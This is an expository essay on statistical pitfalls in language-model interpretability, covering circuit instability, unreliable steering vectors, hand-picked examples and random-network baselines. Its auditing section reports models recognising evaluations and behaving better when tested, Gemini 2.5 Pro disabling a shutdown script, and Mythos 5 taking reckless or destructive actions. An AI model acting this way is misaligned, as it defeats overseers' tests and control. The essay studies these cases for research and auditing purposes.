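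More data may not settle which of two such circuits is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error, which standard statistics can handle, from non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit the observations equally well. The paper recommends more targeted interventions on the network when mechanisms are redundant. Méloux and colleagues note that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it.

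However, the circuits were far from random. When the researchers varied many settings at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 connections appeared in any of them, and a few appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The circuits may share a stable core, while their other connections vary. The overlap measure would not show this, because it counts every connection equally.

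Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers reporting a circuit repeat the search on at least 100 resamples of the prompts, then report the average overlap between the resulting circuits and how much the circuit's error varies. They tentatively propose an overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also want researchers to justify their settings, show how the circuit changes under other settings, and vary the strength of the intervention.

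Only one of the eight combinations in the table, subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, would meet the proposed minimum. Its perfect score comes from very simple prompts that differ in little besides the noun, so a circuit can meet the minimum and still apply only to a very narrow set of sentences.

### Steering that reverses on some inputs

The retest of up to 36 models showed that steering methods can fail on new models. They can also fail on new inputs to the same model. To make a common kind of steering vector, researchers collect pairs of prompts, one ending in an answer that shows some behaviour and one ending in an answer that doesn't. They average the difference in activations across the pairs and add this average to the model's activations while it runs. They usually report the vector's average effect on the model's answers.

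A vector can have a clear average effect and still fail on many inputs. Suppose it shifts the model towards the intended answer by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 2 units across inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error of the average is only 0.06, so the average shift is clearly positive. But if the shifts are normally distributed, the vector pushes the model in the wrong direction on 31% of the inputs.

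Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the effects of steering vectors vary widely from input to input. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes their experiments on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B, in which the vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant portion of inputs. It then looks for the causes in the models' activations.

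Part of the variation came from the answer format rather than the behaviour. The test questions offered answers such as "A" and "B", and the models favoured particular answer tokens even though the training data were balanced. If a vector also makes "A" more likely, steering will look strong on questions where "A" is the intended answer and weak or reversed where it is "B". Asking each question with the answers in both orders would reveal this bias.

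How well steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on which of the two models the researchers used. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other. The later retest found large differences between models, but it covered many more models and mostly tested other methods, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Many vectors still worked but had smaller effects, and the vectors for several behaviours failed after reasonable changes in wording. The vectors carried over best when the model already showed the behaviour without steering, which is when users need them least.

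The share of inputs on which a vector works is more useful than its average effect, because users can work out from the share how often to expect failure. Researchers can estimate it in the same way as the share of people who show an effect.

### More prompts and more varied prompts

Adding prompts from the same template makes an estimate more precise but doesn't test whether the finding extends to other text. Testing that requires prompts that differ in ways that might change the result.

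The indirect-object task shows how the two remedies differ. With 100,000 prompts, the standard error of the 99.3% figure is about 0.03 percentage points. Adding one sentence that repeated the other name changed the figure by nearly 23 percentage points. A million more prompts from the original templates would have made the 99.3% figure more precise but would not have revealed this effect.

The relevant sample size for a claim about sentences of this type is therefore closer to the 15 templates than to the 100,000 prompts. If the circuit passed a separate test on each template, the prevalence formula would give a lower bound of 82% on the share of templates where it works. But the formula assumes a random draw from the sentences the claim covers. All 15 templates introduce two people and then repeat one of the names, so the bound would not apply to sentences with a different structure.

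Adding more prompts of the same kind is still the right remedy when the problem is noise, as it is for connections near a circuit's cutoff. It is sensible to add prompts until the circuit stops changing between resamples, and then to vary the wording, sentence structure and number of names, one at a time. Reporting the result for each kind of prompt separately shows where the explanation stops working, which an overall average would hide.

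Either remedy costs far less than its equivalent in brain imaging, where every extra picture takes up expensive scanner time. A short program can fill templates with new names almost effortlessly, and one prompt doesn't affect the model's response to the next, whereas people get tired and remember earlier pictures. Analyzing the prompts can take more computation than generating them. Exact importance scores require two runs of the model for each connection and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts in GPT-2 small, which is why Méloux and colleagues calculated them only for that model. Varied prompts also take more work to write, because the researcher has to know the right answer to each one and write a matching prompt for the patching.

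## Hand-picked examples and tests on untrained networks

To work out what a neuron or feature in a language model represents, researchers usually read the texts that activate it most strongly. The problem is that they and their readers see only the few top examples, even though the search can cover hundreds of thousands of texts.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT. The sentences came from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded 768 activations from the final layer at the token BERT uses to represent the whole sentence, and treated each activation as a neuron. For a given neuron, they then read the ten sentences from each of the four collections that activated it most.

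Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection. The top Quora questions asked what a particular song means. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and described a historical event. The top sentences from the novels described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have been confident in a meaning that the other two contradict.

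To find out how common this is, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. The top sentences therefore usually had something in common, but each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

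The researchers also tried random directions, each a randomly weighted mixture of all 768 neurons. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of these 33 sets of top sentences, about the same share as for single neurons. Since arbitrary mixtures of neurons usually show a pattern too, finding one in a neuron's top sentences is poor evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

This happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the activations form clusters. Whichever direction researchers choose, the sentences furthest along it tend to come from the same cluster, so they resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the furthest cluster differs from one collection to the next. Unusual sentences make up many of the top examples. In the Quora data, the most unusual 1% of sentences accounted for 48% of all top-ten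 places, although the illusion remained when the researchers left them out.

### Looking beyond the top examples

The ten questions that a neuron responds to most strongly, out of 164,246 from Quora, are about one in 16,000. If 200 of the questions are about songs and the neuron happens to respond strongly to them, all ten can be about songs even if the neuron tracks something else in the other 164,000. Selecting the most extreme examples misleads much as it does when laboratories report only their largest correlations.

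Sampling from the whole range of activations shows what the top examples leave out. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five groups and counted how often a given word occurred in each group. If the neuron encodes something related to the word, the count should rise or fall steadily across the groups. Five numbers in random order have a 1 in 60 chance of rising or falling steadily.

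They did this for every neuron and 915 common words. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs showed a steady change, but only 1.9% did so in all four. That is still about four times the 0.5% expected if the collections were unrelated, so some neurons are consistently related to certain words. These words were mostly ordinary ones such as "can", "is" and "was". The change may also be slight, because each group contained more than 11,000 sentences, enough to make even a small difference look steady.

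Sampling the whole range therefore corrects for the selection of extreme examples but not for a narrow collection of text, so researchers need to do it in several collections. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes a weaker precaution for neurons that predict a particular next word. The study used the Pile, a varied collection built from many smaller ones, and drew each set of top examples from at least two of its parts. Those examples are still the most extreme in the mixture, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

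Brain-imaging researchers similarly tend to show only the regions that pass a significance threshold. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the usual image shows a single active region on the right side of the brain. When they faded the weaker results instead of hiding them, a similar but smaller response appeared on the left. They recommend this kind of image as standard because results just below the threshold are not zero.

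### Case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Some interpretability papers consist mainly of selected cases. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers built a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They then drew attribution graphs, each a diagram of how these features influence one another and the model's next word for a single prompt.

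In one case, the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Claude answered "Austin". The graph suggested that Claude first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested this explanation on Claude itself. They suppressed the features for Texas and activated the ones for California, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento".

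Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published cases from these successes and call those cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". Even in a successful case, they say, the explanation covers only a small fraction of what the model does.

The researchers defend the cases as existence proofs, evidence that a particular mechanism operates in a particular context. As with the talking dog, one case is enough, and selection doesn't weaken such a claim if the test of each case is sound. The researchers mostly ran their tests after choosing the cases, and they labelled the features before measuring the effects of changing them. The method guarantees some of the agreement between graph and test, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

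Selected cases can't show how common a mechanism is. If a mechanism appeared in every prompt the researchers managed to explain, its share of all the prompts they tried could be anywhere from a quarter to 100%. The paper nevertheless states that the model "routinely" uses several intermediate steps to decide its outputs, a claim about frequency that the case studies do little to support.

The study of rhyming poems shows why the unexplained cases matter. Before the model wrote a line that had to rhyme with "grab it", its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and suppressing or replacing them changed how the line ended. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

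One later experiment includes a proper count. The researchers studied a model that colleagues had trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 when they presented the same text without the conversation format. For 100 successes out of 100, the prevalence formula gives a lower bound of 97%, which applies only to short conversations like these.

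### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

An existence proof also requires a method that doesn't find mechanisms where there are none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) recommends checking this on random networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis, without correction for multiple tests, found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.

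The paper's opening example uses a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. They summarised each layer's activations as a set of components and correlated every component with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level, but the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that none would remain significant if they did.

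They also trained a probe to predict from the activations in one layer of an untrained network whether a review was positive. It did better than guessing on sentences it hadn't seen, and correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove this result. The probe probably succeeds because a random network still passes on information about which words it received. If "awful" and "boring" were always replaced by the same code words, a reader could still learn that those code words go with bad reviews. The probe learns about sentiment in a similar way, even though the network has learned nothing about it.

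The remedy is to compare the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. Researchers run the same analysis on *B* random versions of the network and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just enough for significance at the 5% level. The researchers used 100 in each of three experiments with probes:

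| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | All layers much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, from Pythia-160M | Much better | Final layers significantly better |

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over random networks grew in the later layers and might become significant in a test on more than the 1,000 sentences used here. More data can help in this way only after researchers have chosen the right comparison. If they compared BERT with guessing, more sentences would make a misleading result more precise.

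For the map coordinates, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. A high score in the final layer therefore comes mostly from the embeddings, with a small contribution from the trained layers.

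Randomising the whole network tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers added anything. The researchers therefore ask anyone using such a test to report which version they chose.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each.

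An SAE has too many features for people to check, so researchers usually have a language model do it. In this study, Llama 3.1 70B read texts that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. It then read texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. A feature scores well if its description helps the model judge correctly. The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, which avoids the problem of hand-picked examples.

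In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. In the largest model, the scores overlapped across the layers. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with new random noise at each occurrence, so the test can give low scores. To score well, the features apparently needed a consistent input for each token, which a random network also has.

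The features themselves differed in how many different tokens they responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract meanings, while those in the random networks still responded to only one or a few. A feature that responds only to the word "river" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even if the network has learned nothing about rivers.

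Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites their paper under an earlier title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the new title is more careful because it is about the metrics. The result also doesn't hold for every model. The random versions of the smallest Pythia model scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and earlier work had found clear differences between trained and random networks in single-layer language models and in models that play chess. A high average score is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found something the network learned, and the test has to include a random version of the network.

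### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems that researchers often group together as fragility:

| Problem | What goes wrong | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample, random seed or settings, or passes by chance among many tests | More samples and seeds, correction for multiple tests |
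| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A different kind of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | New kinds of experiment, or stricter limits on what counts as an explanation |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researchers measured something other than what they claim | A better measure, a test on random networks, or a narrower claim |

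The first problem is the main one in brain-wide association studies with 25 participants, which is why larger samples helped so much. The circuits that changed when researchers resampled the prompts also have this problem, at least in part. The salmon study and the uncorrected correlations in the random BERT have it too, though they need a correction for multiple tests more than extra data.

More samples don't solve the other three problems. If a researcher explains a behaviour with a circuit of ten attention heads but the network uses 500, testing on a million prompts will only measure the poor fit more precisely. The sentiment probe is an example of mismatch, because it measures whether information is present in the activations, while the claim is that the network computes it. The SAE scores have the same problem, since they measure how easily a model can describe a feature.

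### Many explanations for one behaviour

According to the paper, non-identifiability is the most fundamental problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated it in networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible input pairs, so there is hardly any room for sampling error.

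They tested the two main ways of explaining a network. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its parts do. Many different circuits reproduced XOR perfectly, and the neurons in each circuit they examined could be interpreted as logical steps in several ways.

The second way starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry it out. For example, a network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. To test such an algorithm, researchers change one of its intermediate values, make the matching change in the network and see whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues found that two algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in several places in the network.

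The result shows that an explanation can score perfectly on the usual tests without being the only one that does. Because these networks are tiny, we can't use the result to estimate how many explanations would fit a circuit in a language model. Larger networks have more behaviour to test against, but also many more candidate circuits.

*Dead Salmons* includes an even simpler example, a network with one input, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If researchers disable either unit by setting it to 0, the other still produces the right output. The circuits "A", "B" and "A and B" therefore all reproduce the behaviour perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because A and B are interchangeable.

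Running the network on more inputs can't help, since there are only two. The researchers can instead set A to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 rules out "only A matters" in the same way, which leaves the explanation that includes both units.

Real models also have this kind of redundancy, as the backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small showed. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel pathways for almost every prompt they investigated. In the Dallas example, the model had a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish such pathways.

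### What researchers should report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses these distinctions to list what researchers should report. They should specify the behaviour and the prompts, the kind of explanation they are considering, and how they measure an explanation's errors. They should report how much error remains, whether other explanations fit equally well, and how much the result varies with the data, seeds and settings. They should compare the result with random networks or another null model, and state whether the claim is about prediction, causes or a mechanism. If several explanations fit, they should report all of them instead of choosing one.

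Most of these checks take little compute, because researchers can reuse stored activations and many null models don't require any training. Finding out whether other explanations fit takes more. Méloux and colleagues could check every candidate only because their networks were so small. For a language model, researchers will often be able to say only that they haven't found an alternative.

The paper replies to five other views. Some researchers think better methods will fix these failures without a statistical framework. The paper replies that many of the fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on how complex a probe can be, are already statistical. Others believe a network implements one true algorithm. That may be so, but they still need evidence that singles it out.

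A third group would choose the simplest explanation, which is often sensible but fails when two explanations are equally simple, as with A and B. A fourth group would treat explanations as descriptive statistics and make no causal claims. This works for claims about what information is present, but not for the claim that a component carries out a particular step.

The fifth view is that an explanation is good if it is useful, such as for controlling a model. The paper largely agrees, but notes that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline and a measure of uncertainty. This seems the most practical position for engineers. If steering works reliably on new prompts and beats a random change to the activations, they can use it without knowing whether their explanation is the only one. A researcher who wants to say how the model works still has to address that question.

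The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. The exemption covers much of what attribution graphs are for, since Lindsey and colleagues describe the graphs as hypotheses about the underlying model. But when they claim that the model plans its rhymes or reasons in two steps, the experiments on the model itself have to support the claim.

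## Where the two fields' problems match and where they differ

The comparison between single-model interpretability and small brain-wide studies rests on several premises, and some hold better than others.

### Where the comparison holds

Both fields have often generalised from very few cases. The nine personality correlations from 2013 came from 71 people, and the evidence for a global workspace in language models came mostly from Claude.

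Researchers in both fields also select striking results for publication. In a brain study with 25 people, a correlation is significant only if it exceeds about 0.40, so a reader who knows the sample size can estimate how inflated a published correlation is likely to be. A researcher who publishes the clearest of many attribution graphs applies no fixed threshold, and readers can't allow for the selection unless they know how many graphs failed. Lindsey and colleagues help readers do this by reporting a success rate of about a quarter.

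*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two more problems from neuroscience that have close parallels in interpretability. Research groups got different results from the same brain data and question, much as different search settings give different circuits for one behaviour. Neuroscientists also learned to distrust reverse inference, which means concluding from activity in a brain region that a person is in a particular mental state. One region can take part in many mental functions, so its activity doesn't show which one is occurring. An interpretability researcher makes the same inference by concluding that a model is deceiving someone because a feature labelled "deception" is active.

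### Where the comparison breaks down

A brain-wide association is a correlation across people, so differences in family income or head movement can produce one. Interpretability researchers can rule out such confounders by changing a single activation, keeping the prompt and weights fixed, and checking whether the output changes. Interventions can still mislead. *Dead Salmons* cites work in which replacing part of a layer's activations produced a convincing but false explanation, because the replacement activated an alternative pathway.

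Effects inside a model can also be very large. Replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento. A brain–behaviour correlation, by contrast, can rank in the top 1% and explain only 0.4% of the variation. But an effect that is large in one model can be absent in another, as the retest of DoLa showed.

Repeated measurements of a model cost little and give almost identical results, whereas the brain connectivity measure in the ABCD study had a reliability of only 0.48. Tools that researchers have to train are an exception. For example, the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its random seed.

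Interpretability researchers can build a network that matches the one they are studying but has learned nothing, which neuroscientists can't do with a participant's brain. *Dead Salmons* lists several versions of this control besides full randomisation. Resetting one block of layers tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned. A partly trained copy shows whether the finding appears before training is complete. A random rotation of the activations preserves the distances between them but scrambles the individual neurons, so a finding that survives it doesn't depend on particular neurons.

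All of these advantages strengthen conclusions about the model under study, but none of them provides evidence about another model.

### Variation across models and prompts

Suppose researchers run the same *P* prompts on each of *M* models and average the effect they are interested in. If the models and prompts are random draws from everything the claim covers, the variance of that average is about

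variance = *σ*²<sub>model</sub>/*M* + *σ*²<sub>prompt</sub>/*P* + *σ*²<sub>rest</sub>/(*M* × *P*)

Here *σ*<sub>model</sub> is how much the effect varies from model to model, and *σ*<sub>prompt</sub> is how much it varies from prompt to prompt. The remainder covers other variation, such as prompts that affect some models more than others. The standard error is the square root of the total. Treating both people and faces as samples in a brain-imaging experiment leads to the same kind of formula.

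Here is an invented example. Researchers disable one type of attention head and measure how much a score falls. The standard deviation of the effect is 0.2 across models and 0.3 across prompts, and the remainder is small enough to ignore:

| Models | Prompts | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.04 |

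With one model, increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error only from 0.202 to 0.200. Adding nine more models reduces it by about two-thirds.

Researchers with a single model can't detect most of this uncertainty. The scatter across their 100 prompts gives a standard error of 0.03, so they would report a margin of about ±0.06, but the right margin for models in general is about ±0.40. With 10,000 prompts, the reported margin would shrink to ±0.006 while the right one stayed at about ±0.40, so the larger study would be more misleading.

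But if the claim is only about the model tested, the first term disappears and 0.03 is the correct standard error. The same data can therefore give a precise estimate for one model, yet one too imprecise to be of much use for models in general.

### How much trained networks differ

The formula is useful only if researchers know roughly how large *σ*<sub>model</sub> is. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of variation by training ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier on a standard set of small pictures, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. Each copy classified between 84% and 86% of test images correctly.

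To compare the networks' insides, the researchers gave each network the same 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten categories. For every layer, they calculated the distance between the activations for each pair of images, or 499,500 distances per layer. They then correlated one network's distances with another's and squared the correlation to get the share of variation in common. This method doesn't require matching neurons across networks.

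The networks' first layers were nearly identical, but agreement fell with depth, and in the last layer they shared only 44% of the variation. The lowest figures for two other architectures were 71% and 62%. Changing the random seed made about as much difference as training the networks on entirely separate images of the same categories.

When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category and compared only those averages, the networks shared 88% of the variation. The relationships between categories were fairly similar across networks, which differed mostly in how they arranged individual pictures within a category. A claim about categories may therefore hold across seeds even when a claim about particular images fails.

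Neuroscientists often compare a single network with brain recordings to see whether it processes images as the brain does. Mehrer and colleagues warn that a good or bad match could be partly luck. They advise analysing groups of networks, like groups of experimental participants, and using the measured agreement among the networks to work out how many a study needs.

A standard formula from test theory gives a rough estimate of how many networks are needed. If two networks' distances correlate at *r*, the averages of two separate groups of *k* networks should correlate at about *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Distances that share 44% of their variation correlate at 0.67. The averages would then correlate at about 0.91 for groups of five and 0.95 for groups of ten, so ten networks are plenty for this purpose.

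Other studies found more agreement. *Visual perception of liquids* reports that 100 copies of one network, which differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data, converged on very similar activity. However, the task and the measure of similarity were both different, and the choice of measure matters. When Mehrer and colleagues calculated distances another way, agreement in the last layer rose from 44% to 74%.

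A later study, *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, responds to this warning. The researchers had only one copy of each network, but the layers that best matched the visual areas studied were early or middle ones. Mehrer and colleagues had found agreement above 95% across seeds for the relevant layer of one of these networks, AlexNet. The defence seems fair, because the earlier measurements show that the seed matters little at that depth.

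Language models show a similar spread, with probe results far more stable across seeds than individual neurons. *σ*<sub>model</sub> has no single value, so researchers have to measure it for each kind of finding.

### What "thousands" could mean for models

Brain-wide studies need thousands of people because the correlations are weak. Most claims about mechanisms involve much larger effects. In the invented example, if disabling the heads lowers the score by 0.5 on average, a handful of models would be enough to detect it. Detecting an average effect of 0.1 with 80% power would take about 31 models, from (2.8 × 0.2/0.1)². It would take thousands only if the average effect were about 0.01, which few people would care about.

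Some interpretability research does look for correlations across models, as brain-wide association studies do across people. Da Silva and colleagues looked for architectural features that explain why some models are easier to steer, and found none. Even with all 36 of their models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.33 to be significant, and the true correlation would have to be about 0.47 for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 would take 784 models, the same as the number of people needed in a brain study. Their failure to find an explanation is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

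Researchers could not collect 784 independent language models. Developers train on much the same web text, use similar architectures and learn from one another. Some models also learn from text that other models wrote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are two products built on one network, lists synthetic data from other models among its training data. (A system card is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes when releasing it.)

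Evidence from vision networks suggests that relationships between models matter. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reports that networks from the same family agreed far more than networks from different families. Yet even though the networks were trained on the same dataset, their decision variable correlations were not significantly higher than those between two monkeys. Earlier studies compared networks' errors and found the networks much more alike than humans are, so the degree of dependence between networks also varies with the measure.

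To allow for families, researchers can split the variance between models into two parts:

*σ*²<sub>family</sub>/*F* + *σ*²<sub>within</sub>/*M*

where *F* is the number of families and *M* the total number of models, spread evenly across them. Suppose half of the variance of 0.04 in the invented example lies between families. A thousand seeds of one family then give a standard error of 0.14, no better than two independent models would. The 36 models from 14 families in the steering retest would give about 0.045. A study that reports "1,000 models" may therefore contain much less evidence than one with a few dozen, and readers need to know how many families and developers the models came from.

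### An auditor with one model

Someone deciding whether a particular model is safe to release could fairly object that variation between models doesn't matter to them, because they only need to know about that model. Similarly, a surgeon mapping one patient's language areas doesn't need to study other patients.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a similar position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. It chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on concrete tasks. It also warns that findings in very small models such as GPT-2 small may be quirks, because those models are so unlike frontier models. If that is right, an auditor of Claude would learn more from one good experiment on Claude than from experiments on ten copies of GPT-2 small.

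Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness (the recognition that a situation is a test), the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) uses the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for simple methods, since steering worked better in the audit than more complex techniques.

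Sometimes an auditor doesn't need to look inside the model. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers changed the prompt to give shutdown priority, the model always complied.

Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 with a newer tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather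 than true descriptions, the researchers checked these cases with independent methods, including changes to the prompts. Testing nine other models would not have made the finding more secure, because it concerned only Opus 4.6.

The objection is correct, but the auditor still has only a sample of prompts. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 test scenarios, its true rate on such scenarios could still be as high as 1%. The scenarios may also differ from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is an extreme case, because the model responds to the difference. More scenarios of the same kind would have made the 0% for Sonnet 4.5 more precise but just as misleading.

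The 8% figure is also uncertain. The DeepMind team describes steering as only a partial remedy, and a steering vector can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the vector's label. Anthropic faced this question again with Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that suppressing evaluation awareness led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse. The model may misbehave more in real use than in tests, or asking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the suppression removed a safeguard that would normally work. Mowshowitz says it shouldn't be very hard to find out which.

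Reverse inference is also a risk in interpretability. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, reports that Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. It also reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The strength of that evidence depends on what else activates the same representations. If they are equally active when the model merely reads about someone breaking a rule, they don't show that it is aware of its own transgressions.

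Deployed models also change quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 dates from 9 June, and the one for Mythos 5.1 from 1 September. By 11 November, Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next version in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The results for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 show why an auditor can't assume that a finding from one model holds for a later one. Suppressing evaluation awareness exposed misbehaviour in one model that the ordinary tests had missed entirely, but had only a modest effect on certain behaviours in the other. The tests may have differed, so the contrast doesn't measure how different the models are.

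An auditor can rerun the analysis on each new version, usually with modest effort. This solves the problem of outdated findings, but it still assumes that the method generalizes to the new version. The DeepMind team thinks interpretability contributes to safety mostly through its methods, since few insights into today's models will apply directly to future ones. Testing a method on one model can't establish whether it works on language models in general, as the steering retest showed.

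### Which claims need many models or prompts

| Claim | Models needed | Prompts needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing this activation changed this model's answer to this prompt | One | One |
| At least one language model uses this mechanism | One | A few |
| This model rarely misbehaves in ordinary use | One, tested again after each update | Many, as varied as ordinary use |
| This mechanism is common in language models, or this method usually works on them | Several families, with several seeds where possible | Many, of several kinds |
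| Models with more of one property show more of another | Dozens for a strong correlation, hundreds or thousands for a weak one | Enough to measure each model accurately |

For the first two claims, a null model and a well-chosen intervention matter more than a large sample.

For claims about models in general, the formula shows whether adding models or adding prompts reduces the variance more. With ten models and 100 prompts in the invented example, the model term is 0.0040 and the prompt term is 0.0009. Adding an eleventh model reduces the variance by about four times as much as adding ten more prompts. If the effect instead varied little between models and a lot between prompts, adding prompts would help more. Researchers can find out which case applies by running a pilot study on a few models from different families.
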